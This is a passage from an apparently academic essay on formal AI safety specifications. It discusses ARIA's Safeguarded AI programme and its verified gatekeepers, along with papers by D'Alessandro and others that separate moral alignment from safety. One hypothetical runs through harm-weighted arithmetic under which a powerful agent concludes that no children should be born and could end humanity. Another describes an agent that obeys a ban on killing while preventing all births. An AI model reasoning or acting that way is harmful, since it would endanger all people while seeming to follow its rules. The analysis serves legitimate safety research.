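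Dalrymple and colleagues have two replies to this kind of objection. The first is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that the most dangerous AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if such systems can exist, so can sufficiently accurate world models. Even if this is right, it is about predicting what will happen, and a perfect forecast of the woman's evenings with her husband's voice would not determine whether they harm her.

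### What the Safeguarded AI programme became

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, the programme davidad designed around these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) argued that the main techniques for making existing frontier models safer bring only incremental benefits and can't ensure safety. The plan was to demonstrate useful AI under mathematical guarantees, to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

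In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had dropped an £18 million strand for developing specialized machine learning. Davidad explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then reported on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the programme had also shifted from physical applications, such as energy networks, towards cybersecurity. It explained that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann replaced davidad as director, and he became an adviser.

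In *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents produce large quantities of verified software and other systems. ARIA accepts proposals on a rolling basis from teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which a separate team then tries to break.

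Davidad's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall. A rule such as "block every packet that no rule permits" concerns only digital objects, so a formula can preserve nearly all of its meaning. "Keep the water supply safe" is much less definite. The programme has moved towards properties that are easier to translate, but its stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not the difficulty of defining harm.

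That difficulty remains in the programme's broader aims. Ammann's example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. By that measure, a robot that leaves the woman on the floor adds no risk. Ammann also notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people have to trust the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how those affected could agree on acceptable risks. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) similarly defines AI safety as freedom from "unacceptable risk of harm" and describes acceptability as a social rather than a technical notion.

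### Keeping the meaning and still being dangerous

Even a perfect translation might not make a system safe. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) distinguishes moral alignment from safety. A system is morally aligned only if it has rules that can assess almost any action, largely guide its behaviour, and have a good claim to be called moral. It is safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot that only a few thick-skinned researchers can reach is safe but not morally aligned. An agent could also follow a respectable moral theory and still be a threat to everyone.

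D'Alessandro argues that this can happen even with deontology, the family of theories based on duties and prohibitions. His themes include antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. A rule against harm could lead to this view. Suppose an agent gives harm four times the weight of benefit, as many people who take "do no harm" seriously might. A child whose life will contain 100 units of benefit and 30 of harm scores 100 − 4 × 30 = −20, so the agent concludes that nobody should have the child. A powerful agent that acted on this conclusion could end humanity without misunderstanding its rule.

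When safety conflicts with moral behaviour and a catastrophe is possible, D'Alessandro would put safety first, because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction. They also can't be sure that an agent is acting morally, because that requires them to choose the right rules and instil them reliably, and the agent to apply them correctly and approximate them well where it can't apply them directly.

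*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the opposite conflict. A delivery robot on a bridge may have to risk pushing one person off to save another from drowning. Morality might require the attempt, though few people would call it safe. The paper's agent acts on ranked reasons, so its teachers can put safety constraints first or let stronger reasons override some of them. This is an attempt to satisfy the third claim, because the agent's reasons are part of its design. But if the rescue can override the ban on pushing, nobody can prove G ¬pushed, only that the agent pushes someone when its ranking permits it.

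*Absolutist AI* (2023) defends absolute bans on the grounds that people may not know what an advanced system wants, so they should make sure there are some things it would never do to get it. Under an absolute ban on killing, no number of cured headaches can justify killing someone. The property G ¬V ("V is never true") already has this form, since no benefit elsewhere in a run can compensate for a state in which V is true. However, it rules out only what V covers, so an agent could obey an absolute ban on killing while preventing all future births.
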